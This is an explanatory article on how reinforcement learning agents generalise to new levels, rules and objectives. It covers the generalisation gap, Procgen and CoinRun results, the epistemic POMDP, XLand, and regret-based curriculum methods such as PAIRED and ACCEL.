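# How agents generalise to new objectives and environments

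## What it means for an agent to generalise

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and observes the result. An agent generalises when it acts well in situations that its training did not contain. For years, most researchers tested agents on the same tasks they had trained them on. An agent would practise one Atari game for the equivalent of weeks and then play the same game for its score, which gives little idea of how it would play if the game changed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) collects research on measuring generalisation, and the definitions below mostly follow it.

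The environment is what the agent acts in, usually modelled as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states (in Pong, the positions and speeds of the ball and both paddles), a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. Often the agent sees only part of the state, such as the current screen, and an observation function specifies which part.

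The reward is a number the environment gives after each action, such as a point for getting the ball past the opponent. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one play from start to finish.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In nearly all the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's weights.

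Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and collects rewards, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

Behaviour cloning trains a network on recordings of someone else playing, teaching it to predict that player's actions without using a reward. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), such recordings can include purposeful behaviour that trial and error is slow to find when rewards are rare, though the policy also inherits the uneven skill of the people it copies.

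### Contexts, and the generalisation gap

An agent can only generalise if there is more than one environment, so the formal treatment starts with a family of environments. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context $c$ to the description above. The context determines which member of the family the agent is in, including the level, the rules, the look of the screen and the objective. It stays constant within an episode and may change between episodes. In a game with computer-generated levels, $c$ can be the random seed used to generate each level. For a self-driving car, Kirk and colleagues would include the city, the weather, the road surface and the destination in $c$.

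Training draws contexts from one set, $C_{\text{train}}$, and testing draws them from another, $C_{\text{test}}$. In Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels, the usual training set is 200 seeds and the test covers every seed the generator accepts. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) uses racing cars as contexts and holds some out for testing. The agent may or may not observe the context $c$ directly. SPARC's policy has access to it during training but not at test time.

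Write $J(\pi, C)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ over contexts drawn from the set $C$. The generalisation gap is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

Suppose an agent scores 10, 9, 8 and 9 on four training levels and 7, 2, 5 and 2 on four held-out ones. The averages are 9 and 4, so the gap is 5.

The gap is easy to misread. An agent that presses buttons at random might average 1 on both sets, for a gap of zero. The held-out levels may also be harder, so that even an ideal player would show a gap. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at held-out performance first and using the gap as a supplement, either to separate methods with similar test scores or to reassure someone who cares more about avoiding surprises than about the highest expected score. A policy can also have a good average score $J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$ and still die on the same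 level every time. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the stricter aim of acting optimally in every environment rather than in the average case.

Some studies use a third set of contexts. The method in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has partial access to a set of validation environments much larger than the training set. This can be sensible, but once a method has used those environments to guide training, a good score on them is no longer evidence about held-out cases.

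The formalism does not guarantee that generalisation is possible, because it is easy to construct a family in which the training contexts carry no information about the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues also doubt that any method improves generalisation in every family, since a bias that helps in one may hurt in another. A claim that an agent generalises is incomplete unless it specifies the training and test contexts.

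### How far the test lies from the training

Kirk and colleagues illustrate how far test conditions can be from training conditions using a simulated world with adjustable friction and gravity. During training, either can vary between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1.

A test with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is a new sample from the training range. The agent may never have trained with exactly that friction, but it has trained with both lower and higher values.

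Setting both friction and gravity to 0.5 tests the agent on a new combination. The agent experienced each value in training, but friction and gravity never changed at the same time. Training in which they varied together would make this test easier.

A test with friction at 0.2 or gravity at 1.5 lies outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning policy to do the right thing there. They think it would also need prior knowledge, helpful assumptions built into the network, or a way to adapt during the test. They expect the most difficulty with factors that have no natural order, such as the type of enemy. If an agent has trained with up to five enemies, a test with seven extends a scale it has already seen, but a new type of enemy doesn't fall on any such scale.

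When levels are generated from a random seed alone, researchers often cannot tell which of these cases they are testing, because they cannot tell from the seed which factors varied. Kirk and colleagues therefore favour environments where the experimenter can set at least some of the factors by hand.

### What can change

Distance is one question and the thing that changes is another. Games supply clean examples of each kind of change.

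- Appearance. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, turned the paddle and ball in Breakout red and left the rest of the game alone.
- Layout. They also gave Ms. Pac-Man a different maze, with the same dots to eat and the same ghosts to avoid.
- Dynamics. In their altered Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. In the original it follows the ball.
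- Controls. Some Minecraft agents work through low-level movement and camera actions. Others call ready-made commands in a scripting layer, and a policy built for one cannot operate the other.
- Objective. An agent that has learned to find diamonds in Minecraft might next have to kill the Ender Dragon, which Scientific American (2025) described as an even bigger target. The blocks, physics and keys are as before.
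- The whole game. Going from Breakout to Space Invaders changes nearly everything at once, although in both games the player slides something sideways along the bottom of the screen.

The formalism represents appearance in the observation function, layout in the starting states, dynamics in the transition function and the objective in the reward. Controls are harder to fit because the definition lets the context change everything except the set of actions. A common workaround is to have every game take the same keyboard and mouse input. The actions are then formally identical but their effects differ, so a change of controls becomes a change of dynamics, and the agent still has to learn what the keys do.

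Researchers have studied some of these changes more than others. Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' list, 42 vary the starting state and 29 the observations, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics, and none varies the reward alone. This is partly because rearranging or repainting a level is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Varying the reward is also difficult because the agent needs some indication of what the current reward is. If two contexts look identical but reward opposite actions, no single policy can do well in both from the first move.

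### What the agent may do at test time

A test score also depends on what the agent may do with the new case before the scoring starts, and during it.

Zero-shot testing is the strictest arrangement, allowing no further training on the new case and no practice attempts. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, a policy with a memory may still change its behaviour within the episode based on how the environment responds.

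In test-time adaptation, the agent can improve during the test. It might explore for a while, keep notes between attempts, or look up recorded examples of good play in the new game.

Fine-tuning continues training on data from the new case until the weights suit it. A fine-tuned policy can score well on a game whose rules it could not handle at all before, so its score measures how useful the old weights were as a starting point. Only the zero-shot score, taken before fine-tuning, can show whether the old policy had generalised.

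### A small change that defeats a trained policy

The standard historical example comes from *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018). Many Atari 2600 cartridges came with several modes, variants of the game that the designers added to keep human players entertained. The modes are a convenient test of generalisation because the console's limited hardware kept the differences between them small, and nobody chose those differences with learning agents in mind.

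The agent was DQN, a reinforcement learning method in which a network estimates the expected return of each available action. Farebrother and colleagues trained it for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games, then tested it zero-shot on other modes. For comparison, they trained new networks directly on those modes and also fine-tuned the original networks. The figures below are a selection of their scores, averaged over five runs.

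| Game and mode | What the mode changes | Default policy, zero-shot | Default policy, fine-tuned for 50M frames | Fresh policy, 50M frames in the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 4 | some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, mode 1 | more and faster traffic, with buses | 0.2 | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| Hero, mode 1 | play starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 496.7 | 1,425.2 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | bricks stay invisible until hit | 43.4 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
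| Space Invaders, mode 1 | the shields move from side to side | 258.9 | 926.1 | 753.6 |

In Freeway the player walks a chicken across a busy road, and a person would say that going up and avoiding the cars works in every mode. DQN scored 31.4 on the default mode, close to the best possible. When some of the cars varied their speed, the same policy scored half as much.

Mode 1 shows why the gap alone would mislead. Much of the fall from 31.4 to 0.2 reflects a harder game, since a fresh network scores only 4.8 there after the same amount of training. Difficulty does not explain the whole drop, however, because an agent that ignores the screen and repeats a single action for the whole episode, which in Freeway can only mean walking straight up, scores about 5, far more than the trained policy.

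Farebrother and colleagues also tested the network at intervals during training. In both versions of Freeway's mode 1 that they tried, its score first rose as it improved at the default game, then fell with further training. This is the usual sign that a policy is overfitting to details of the one mode it was trained on. Two standard remedies, randomly switching off parts of the network during training and penalising large weights, raised the zero-shot scores in Freeway from 0.2 to 5.8 in mode 1 and from 15.8 to 20.6 in mode 4. The effect was inconsistent across the other games.

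The fine-tuning results differ from the zero-shot results and are less consistent. In four of the five rows, starting from the old weights led to a better score than training from scratch, although the fine-tuned networks had by then seen 100 million frames in total. In Hero, the old weights seem to have lowered the score, though the runs varied a lot.

To test whether people also struggle with such changes, Blüml and colleagues recruited more than 120 people to play, and chose mostly variants that make a game easier, or at least no harder. Human scores went up on 13 of 15 games and fell clearly on one, Ms. Pac-Man with the new maze. The agents' scores mostly fell sharply. With the red paddle and ball in Breakout, an agent trained with PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, dropped from 391 points to 4. In Pong with the idle opponent, the same agent went from winning by 18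 points to losing by 15. Even IMPALA, the most robust conventional agent in the study, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

The comparison somewhat favours the humans, who had fifteen minutes with each variant and could learn as they played, while the agents were tested zero-shot with frozen weights. I doubt this explains a drop from 391 to 4 after a change of colour. A more important limit on the result is that each policy had trained on one game in one mode, so nothing in its training showed that colour, or an opponent's habits, could vary.

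### Reusing the algorithm and reusing the policy

In this field, "general" can also describe an algorithm that learns many kinds of task without being retuned for each, which is easy to confuse with the meaning above. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that handles more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, with a single configuration. Earlier algorithms usually needed an expert to retune them for each new kind of task. DreamerV3 was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a staged series of easier tasks.

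DreamerV3 uses the same learning procedure for every task, with the same network design, learning rates and method of rescaling rewards of different sizes, but it doesn't carry over the weights. As Luo and colleagues point out, it learns a separate model and policy for each task. The network trained to find diamonds in Minecraft can't play Pong, and the Minecraft run alone took nine days on one graphics processor. Hafner and colleagues left a single model shared across domains to future work.

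The Minecraft policy generalises in the narrower sense, since every episode takes place in a newly generated world. These worlds differ in layout but share their rules, controls and objective.

Generalist game agents, which play many games with one set of weights, come closer to reusing a policy. However, sharing weights does not prove transfer, because a large enough network could learn a separate skill for each of forty games, none of which helps it play a forty-first. Only testing the agent on a game left out of training can show whether its skills transfer.

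## Why agents that master their training levels fail on new ones

An agent trained on some levels of a game can fail on new ones, even when the rules, controls and objective are the same and one generator produced all the levels.

Agents fail on new levels partly because they memorise the training levels. Reinforcement learning increases the return on those levels, regardless of how the agent achieves it. In a platform game with ten training levels, for example, one policy might jump whenever a pit is close. Another might jump when a certain purple hill reaches the middle of the screen, because level 4 has a pit there, and use a similar cue for each of the other nine levels. Both policies would complete all ten levels, so the training score would not favour the first. But the second policy's cues would be useless on an eleventh level.

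*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced Procgen, describes an experiment in which agents always played a game's levels in the same order, moving to the next level after finishing one, roughly as in an Atari game. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the experimenters replaced the fixed sequence with randomly chosen levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

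### How many levels it takes

One of the early measurements of generalisation used CoinRun, a simple platform game that later became part of Procgen. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed the game so that existing algorithms could master it if trained on enough levels. The character starts at the far left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal.

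Each agent trained with PPO on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply in which almost every episode was a new level. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels repeated each one more often. The agents were then tested zero-shot on held-out levels. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs, for a small three-layer network and a deeper one.

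| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks scored almost perfectly on those levels but failed a third of new ones. The deeper network's gap between training and new levels shrank to about two points at 4,000 training levels and almost disappeared at 16,000. The small network's gap also nearly closed, but about a third of the narrowing came from a drop in its training score.

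The number of training levels an agent needs to perform as well on new levels as on training ones depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only the cells around it, the deeper network with an added memory component solved 99% of its 16,000 training mazes and 87% of new ones. It needed somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes to do equally well on both. In a larger version of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 in training and 2.2 on new levels.

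In that larger version, agents with unlimited levels scored 16.0 in training, more than agents with only 100 levels. In image classification, by contrast, a bigger training set usually makes the training score worse. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as a curriculum because what an agent learns on one level helps it on another.

In the Procgen experiments, agents trained for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each of 16 games. In almost every game, they overfitted strongly to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on training ones. For routine comparisons, the designers recommended 500 training levels at the hard setting, near the point where generalisation begins to appear, or 200 at an easier setting that needs about an eighth of the computing power.

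### Later scores on Procgen

Most later work uses the 200-level version. To average across games, researchers rescale each score so that 0 is what a policy scores without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the best possible score.

In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) raised the mean test score of VSOP, an algorithm built to explore more effectively, from 0.42 to 0.64. They gave the network the last 16 frames instead of one, let its filters work across time as well as space, and doubled the number of filters. A smaller version of these changes helped PPO much less and lowered its score in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO doesn't collect enough new experience for a more powerful network to use, but have not tested this directly.

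Some failures on new levels seem to come from low-resolution input. Procgen normally shows the agent 64 by 64 pixels. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) raised this to up to 112 by 112 and changed the network to average its features over the whole image. Their best test score was 0.674, against 0.527 for the best version of the standard network. The improvements were largest in games with small or distant objects. These scores are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Jesson and Jiang's best agent scores a similar 0.70 by that measure. Most of Trumpp and colleagues' agents still scored about 0.9 on the training levels, and even at the highest resolution, their largest network of the new design had a gap of 0.23 between training and test scores.

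Longer training may only improve the training score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on Heist, a game in which the player collects keys in a maze to reach a gem. Increasing training from 8 million to 25 million steps and running more copies of the game in parallel raised the return on training levels from 4.4 to 6.9. The return on new levels stayed at about 3, which an agent can also get there by acting at random.

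### Uncertainty about the environment

So far this resembles overfitting in image classification, where a network has too few examples to find the general rule. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that reinforcement learning has a further problem, because the best policy for the training levels can be the wrong kind of policy for new ones, even when both come from the same distribution.

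Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map correctly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking was never the best choice in training.

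The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the zoo is formally a fully observed Markov decision process. But the robot is uncertain how to interpret a new map, and Ghosh and colleagues treat that missing knowledge as a hidden part of the environment.

1. Let $D$ be everything the agent could learn from its training levels. Many possible environments $M$ are consistent with $D$. They agree about the training levels and differ about new ones.
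2. Start with a prior $P(M)$, which says how plausible each environment was before training. Updating it on $D$ gives a posterior $P(M \mid D)$, which says how plausible each one is afterwards.
3. At test time the agent is in one of these environments. It sees the state, such as the screen, but nothing on the screen tells it which $M$ is the real one.
4. This is equivalent to a game in which someone draws $M$ from $P(M \mid D)$ before each episode, keeps it fixed until the episode ends, and never reveals it.

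A decision problem with a hidden part is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP, because what is hidden is a matter of the agent's knowledge. They prove that, if the prior is right, a policy's expected return at test time is its average return over the posterior:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right].$$

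The agent should therefore use the policy that maximises this average, and that policy can differ greatly from the best one for any single environment. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another gives −2 in the first and 1 in the second, and a third always gives 0. An agent without memory should choose the third action every time, even though it is not the best action in either environment.

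### A choice between two doors

A small example shows what the best policy looks like. At the start of each level, the agent sees a sign that determines which of two doors is correct. It can keep trying until it succeeds, and each wrong choice counts as one failure. The agent has learned every sign in the training levels, so there it always opens the correct door first. A new level has an unfamiliar sign. Given the agent's experience, the left door is correct with probability 0.7 and the right door with probability 0.3.

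A policy that always chooses the door more likely to be right succeeds on the first try 70% of the time. The sign looks the same after each failure, so in the other 30% of cases the policy opens the same wrong door forever, which makes its overall expected number of failures infinite.

Now suppose the agent has no memory but chooses at random, opening the left door with probability $q$ on every attempt. If the left door is right, it expects $1/q - 1$ failures before succeeding, and if the right door is right, $1/(1-q) - 1$. The overall expectation is

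$$F(q) = \frac{0.7}{q} + \frac{0.3}{1-q} - 1.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q/(1-q) = \sqrt{0.7/0.3}$, so $q \approx 0.60$ and $F(q) \approx 0.92$. In general, the best memoryless policy for this kind of problem chooses each option in proportion to the square root of its probability. Choosing in proportion to the probabilities themselves, with $q = 0.7$, gives 1 expected failure, the same as tossing a fair coin.

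An agent with memory can try the left door and, if that fails, the right one. It fails at most once, and 0.3 times on average.

All of these agents could behave identically in training. Once an agent's first choice is always correct, its score no longer depends on how it would respond to a mistake, so training doesn't reward it for learning to try something else.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the same idea with pictures of clothing. An agent had up to 20 attempts to name the category of each picture and lost a point for every wrong answer. After training on 10,000 pictures, DQN either named a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until its attempts ran out. Two other versions did better on new pictures. One chose at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely. All three versions scored the same on the training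 pictures.

Something similar seems to happen in Miner, a Procgen game about digging for diamonds. A PPO policy gives a probability for each action, and the experimenter can sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. Keshari found that on new levels, sampling scored 5.9, while always taking the most likely action scored 0.6, below the 1.2 for random play. A plausible reason is that the agent gets stuck repeating a move that doesn't work, though the experiments do not establish this. In FruitBot, however, taking the most likely action scored higher than sampling in all six runs.

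### Accidental cues

An agent can also rely on a cue that appears alongside the right action in its training data but does not make that action right. In behaviour cloning, researchers call this causal confusion.

Suppose a stealth game shows an icon while the player is crouching. People crouch when a guard looks their way, and hold the key down for a few seconds. In nearly every recorded frame where the player is pressing the crouch key, the icon was already on in the previous frame. A network can therefore predict the crouch key almost perfectly by copying the icon, without using any information about the guards. When the network plays on its own, the icon is off at the start, so the network never crouches.

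Testing the policy on held-out recordings would not reveal the mistake, because the icon and the key go together there too. The policy has to play for the mistake to show. Hiding the icon could improve the policy, even though it removes information.

Trial and error would correct this mistake, since an agent that never crouches gets caught during training, but it doesn't correct reliance on a cue that works on every training level. In CoinRun, for example, an agent can run right, ignore the coin and still succeed until someone moves the coin.

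Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identified a less obvious source of such cues. PPO and similar algorithms also train a value function, which estimates future return and usually shares most of its network with the policy. Raileanu and Fergus compared two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game, that open with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs. One has a black background and takes 24 steps to finish, and the other has a blue background and takes 50. The right first move is the same in both.

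The values differ because the algorithm discounts later rewards. With Procgen's usual discount of 0.999 per step, the final reward of 10 is worth about 9.76 at the start of the short level and 9.51 at the start of the long one. The network has to use the background to predict that difference from the opening screen. The policy shares features with the value estimate, so it may come to depend on the background too.

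Raileanu and Fergus gave the policy and the value function separate networks. A policy network trained alone learns poorly, so they also trained it to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the policy would otherwise do. The advantage depends less on the length of the level than the value does. They also penalised features that revealed which of two screens came earlier in an episode. The resulting agent had the best Procgen results at the time.

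### What the usual remedies can and cannot fix

In the CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues tried several standard remedies with 500 training levels. Penalising large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network both narrowed the gap between training and test scores. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also improved test scores, and so did data augmentation, which here meant covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles. Combining three of these methods was only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they address much the same problem. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of them.

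Regularisation makes it harder for a network to depend on incidental details, but it doesn't specify which details are incidental. In data augmentation, the designer specifies them by choosing what to vary, so the method works only if the designer chooses correctly. In Procgen's Plunder, the player must sink ships of a particular colour, so recolouring the ships at random would remove information the agent needs. Image augmentation also leaves the layout and rules of each level unchanged.

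These methods don't teach an agent what to do when its first guess is wrong. Random actions can help, as in the door example, but only in the right places. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a repeatedly forking path whose goal is equally likely to be at the far left or far right end. The best memoryless policy picks a direction at random at the first fork and keeps to it, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success. With ten forks, a policy that also has a 10% chance of taking a wrong turn at each of the other nine succeeds on about 19% of attempts. A policy that always goes left never succeeds when the goal is on the right.

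An ensemble, a group of separately trained policies, can show where the agent ought to be unsure. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels. It combines them by taking the highest probability any policy gives each action, then rescaling these to sum to 1. For example, with only two policies, if both give left 0.9 and right 0.1, the combined policy does too. If one instead gives left 0.2 and right 0.8, the combined policy gives left about 0.53 and right about 0.47. A penalty during training discourages each policy from straying far from the combined one.

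LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. The difference was clearest in Maze with only 50 training levels, where LEEP avoided a decline that left PPO's test score below the untrained network's. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty also beat PPO in Maze, but by less.

LEEP's four policies only roughly represent the full range of environments that fit the training data. If a misleading cue works on all the training levels, all four can learn it and agree on the wrong action. The policies also have no memory, so in the door example even a perfect version of LEEP would average 0.92 failures, three times as many as an agent that remembers which door it has tried.

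### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models start with broad knowledge from pre-training and usually have some memory of the episode. Reinforcement learning may or may not make them overfit in the same way. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such training carries over to new puzzles. The agent draws a path across a grid and has to work out the rules from rejected attempts. It receives the board as text, along with a record of recent attempts, so it can see what has already failed.

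Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 22 of these games and tested it on 17 others with different rules. Its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures efficiency relative to human players. It also improved on games that combined familiar rules in new ways and on games with entirely new kinds of rule, and its scores on four outside tests of discovery-related reasoning rose by an average of 4.1 points. A 9-billion-parameter model did not improve with the same training.

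The larger model therefore learned something that helped on new games, though the effect was small. Both of its scores come from runs with extended reasoning switched off, and the untrained model scored 6.4 with reasoning at its highest setting. The model may still have overfitted, because its score on the training games could have risen much more than its score on new ones. In CoinRun, the deeper network solved more new levels when it trained on 500 levels instead of 100, but still scored 19 points lower on new levels than on training levels.

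## Training on generated environments, and choosing which ones

In CoinRun, agents stopped failing on new levels once they had trained on thousands of others. A level generator can supply new levels for as long as training lasts. It builds each level from a set of parameters, so the designer has to decide how to pick parameters instead of picking the levels directly.

The simplest rule is domain randomisation. The designer sets a range for each parameter, such as floor friction or obstacle positions, and the generator draws a random value from that range for every episode. Roboticists use this to train policies in simulation when they don't know a machine's exact friction and weight, hoping that the real values lie within the ranges.

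Domain randomisation raises the average return over all draws, but Dennis, Jaques and colleagues point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) that this does not guarantee a good result on any particular difficult draw. Random draws also rarely contain much structure. If a generator fills each cell of a grid with probability 1/4, a given line of eight cells will form an unbroken wall in about one level in 65,000. An agent could therefore train for a long time without having to find its way around a long wall, let alone through a maze.

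### XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) randomised the game as well as the level. They built XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a task has three parts.

- The world is the terrain, the starting positions of players and objects, and the gadget each player carries, which either freezes objects or temporarily removes an object or player.
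- The game gives each player a goal, made from about 200 simple conditions such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". A goal can require several conditions at once and can offer alternatives. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen.
- The co-players are other policies, which may compete or cooperate with the agent.

A goal in XLand can have up to three alternatives of three conditions each, which allows more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games. The agent sees its own goal and a first-person view. It earns a reward of 1 for every time step in which its goal is met, up to 900 per episode.

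Most of these tasks are useless to any given agent because they are too easy or too hard. The training system tested each proposed task by running the agent and a random policy on it ten times each. For example, it might keep a task only if the agent beat the random policy by at least 2 points every time but never scored above 450. The system adjusted these thresholds during training. In the first two of five generations, the agents also practised achieving a goal and then undoing it, which pushed them to explore. Without the filter and this exercise, an agent trained from scratch learned nothing useful.

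The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues tested it zero-shot on 11,746 held-out tasks, which combined each of 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with each of seven co-players. It earned some reward on 95% of the tasks, and people could not earn any on the rest. Its median score was 112% of the score achieved by the best mixture of previously trained agents, and its 10th-percentile score was 82% on the same scale.

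A hand-made set of 42 tasks included capture the flag, hide and seek and king of the hill, none of which had appeared in training. The agent averaged 585 out of 900 on these tasks, at least 65% of what a perfect player could get. Earning some reward is an easy standard to meet, since one rewarded time step is enough. In one game of capture the flag, the agent brought the opponent's cube back to its base and scored, but the opponent soon removed the agent from play and took the cube back.

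XLand's controls, physics and set of conditions never changed, so the held-out games were new combinations of familiar parts. A later DeepMind agent, AdA, trained in a version of XLand where it had to discover some of the rules during play.

### Regret

The XLand filter compares the agent with a random policy, which shows that the agent can do something on a level but not how much it has left to learn there. Regret measures that directly. If $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the level with parameters $\theta$, then

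$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi).$$

Suppose a maze generator can produce three kinds of level.

| Level | Share of random draws | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open room | 95% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B: winding maze | 1% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C: goal walled in | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random sampling usually selects level A, where the agent has little left to learn. Choosing the level with the lowest return selects C, which nobody can solve, while choosing the one with the highest regret selects B. Once the agent's return on B reaches 0.75, its regret there falls to 0.05 and A becomes the better choice.

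Dennis and colleagues called the general problem unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, and the algorithm takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over the parameter values. The agent trains on levels drawn from that distribution, which changes its policy, and the algorithm then produces a new distribution. Domain randomisation is the special case that ignores the policy. The rule that picks C is also an established method, minimax training, in which an adversary sets the parameters to minimise the agent's return. When Dennis and colleagues let such an adversary push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

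### Three ways to find high-regret levels

Regret depends on the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' PAIRED algorithm estimates it with a second agent.

1. An adversary network builds a level. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then the blocks one at a time.
2. The agent being trained, called the protagonist, and a second agent, the antagonist, each play the level several times.
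3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The adversary earns nothing from an unsolvable level because both agents fail. If faster solutions earn more reward, PAIRED also favours the easiest level that the protagonist cannot yet solve. For example, if the protagonist scores 0 on two mazes, while the antagonist scores 0.9 on the short one and 0.5 on the long one, the adversary earns more from the short maze until the protagonist learns to solve it.

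Dennis and colleagues trained agents that could see only the area around them, then tested them zero-shot on human-designed mazes. PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts in a labyrinth and 18% in a harder maze. Minimax agents succeeded in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained by domain randomisation never succeeded in either maze. Domain randomisation also did well on simpler tests that changed only the number of randomly placed blocks.

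Prioritized Level Replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in a 2020 paper of that name, draws levels at random and stores the most useful ones, without a second agent or an adversary. In each round, the agent plays either a new level or a stored one. The algorithm scores the level by the size of the errors in the agent's value function, its estimate of future return, because large errors suggest the agent has more to learn there. It replays levels more often if their scores are high or out of date. In a 2021 variant, the agent trains only on replayed levels and plays new ones only so that the algorithm can score them.

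Another way to score a level is to take the agent's highest return on it so far and subtract the return its value function predicts. If the agent once reached 0.7 on level B by luck and the value function predicts 0.2, the estimate is 0.5, close to the true regret of 0.6. If the agent never got past 0.2, the estimate is 0, the same as for the unsolvable level C.

Replay can only reuse levels that random sampling has found. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), also edits levels. It can start with empty rooms. It makes small random changes, such as adding or removing a block, to levels the agent has just replayed, and stores the results that score well. Over many edits, this can produce complicated mazes that a single random draw would almost never generate.

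### What minimax regret guarantees

The theory behind these methods concerns the policy they would reach if training fully succeeded, which is the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi).$$

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's protagonist has such a policy if none of the three networks could do better by changing alone, and the adversary and antagonist could not do better by changing together. They also prove that, under some conditions, this policy solves every level that can be solved.

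Suppose every success scores between 0.8 and 1, every failure scores between 0 and 0.1, and some policy succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's regret is at most 0.2 on a solvable level and 0.1 on an unsolvable one. Any policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so it cannot minimise worst-case regret. This holds whenever the gap between success and failure scores is larger than the spread within either group.

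Minimax training has no such guarantee. A single unsolvable level limits every policy's worst return to 0.1, so worst-case return no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. Domain randomisation can also miss the best policy, because failing a rare maze may lower the average return less than walking slightly more slowly through the common open rooms.

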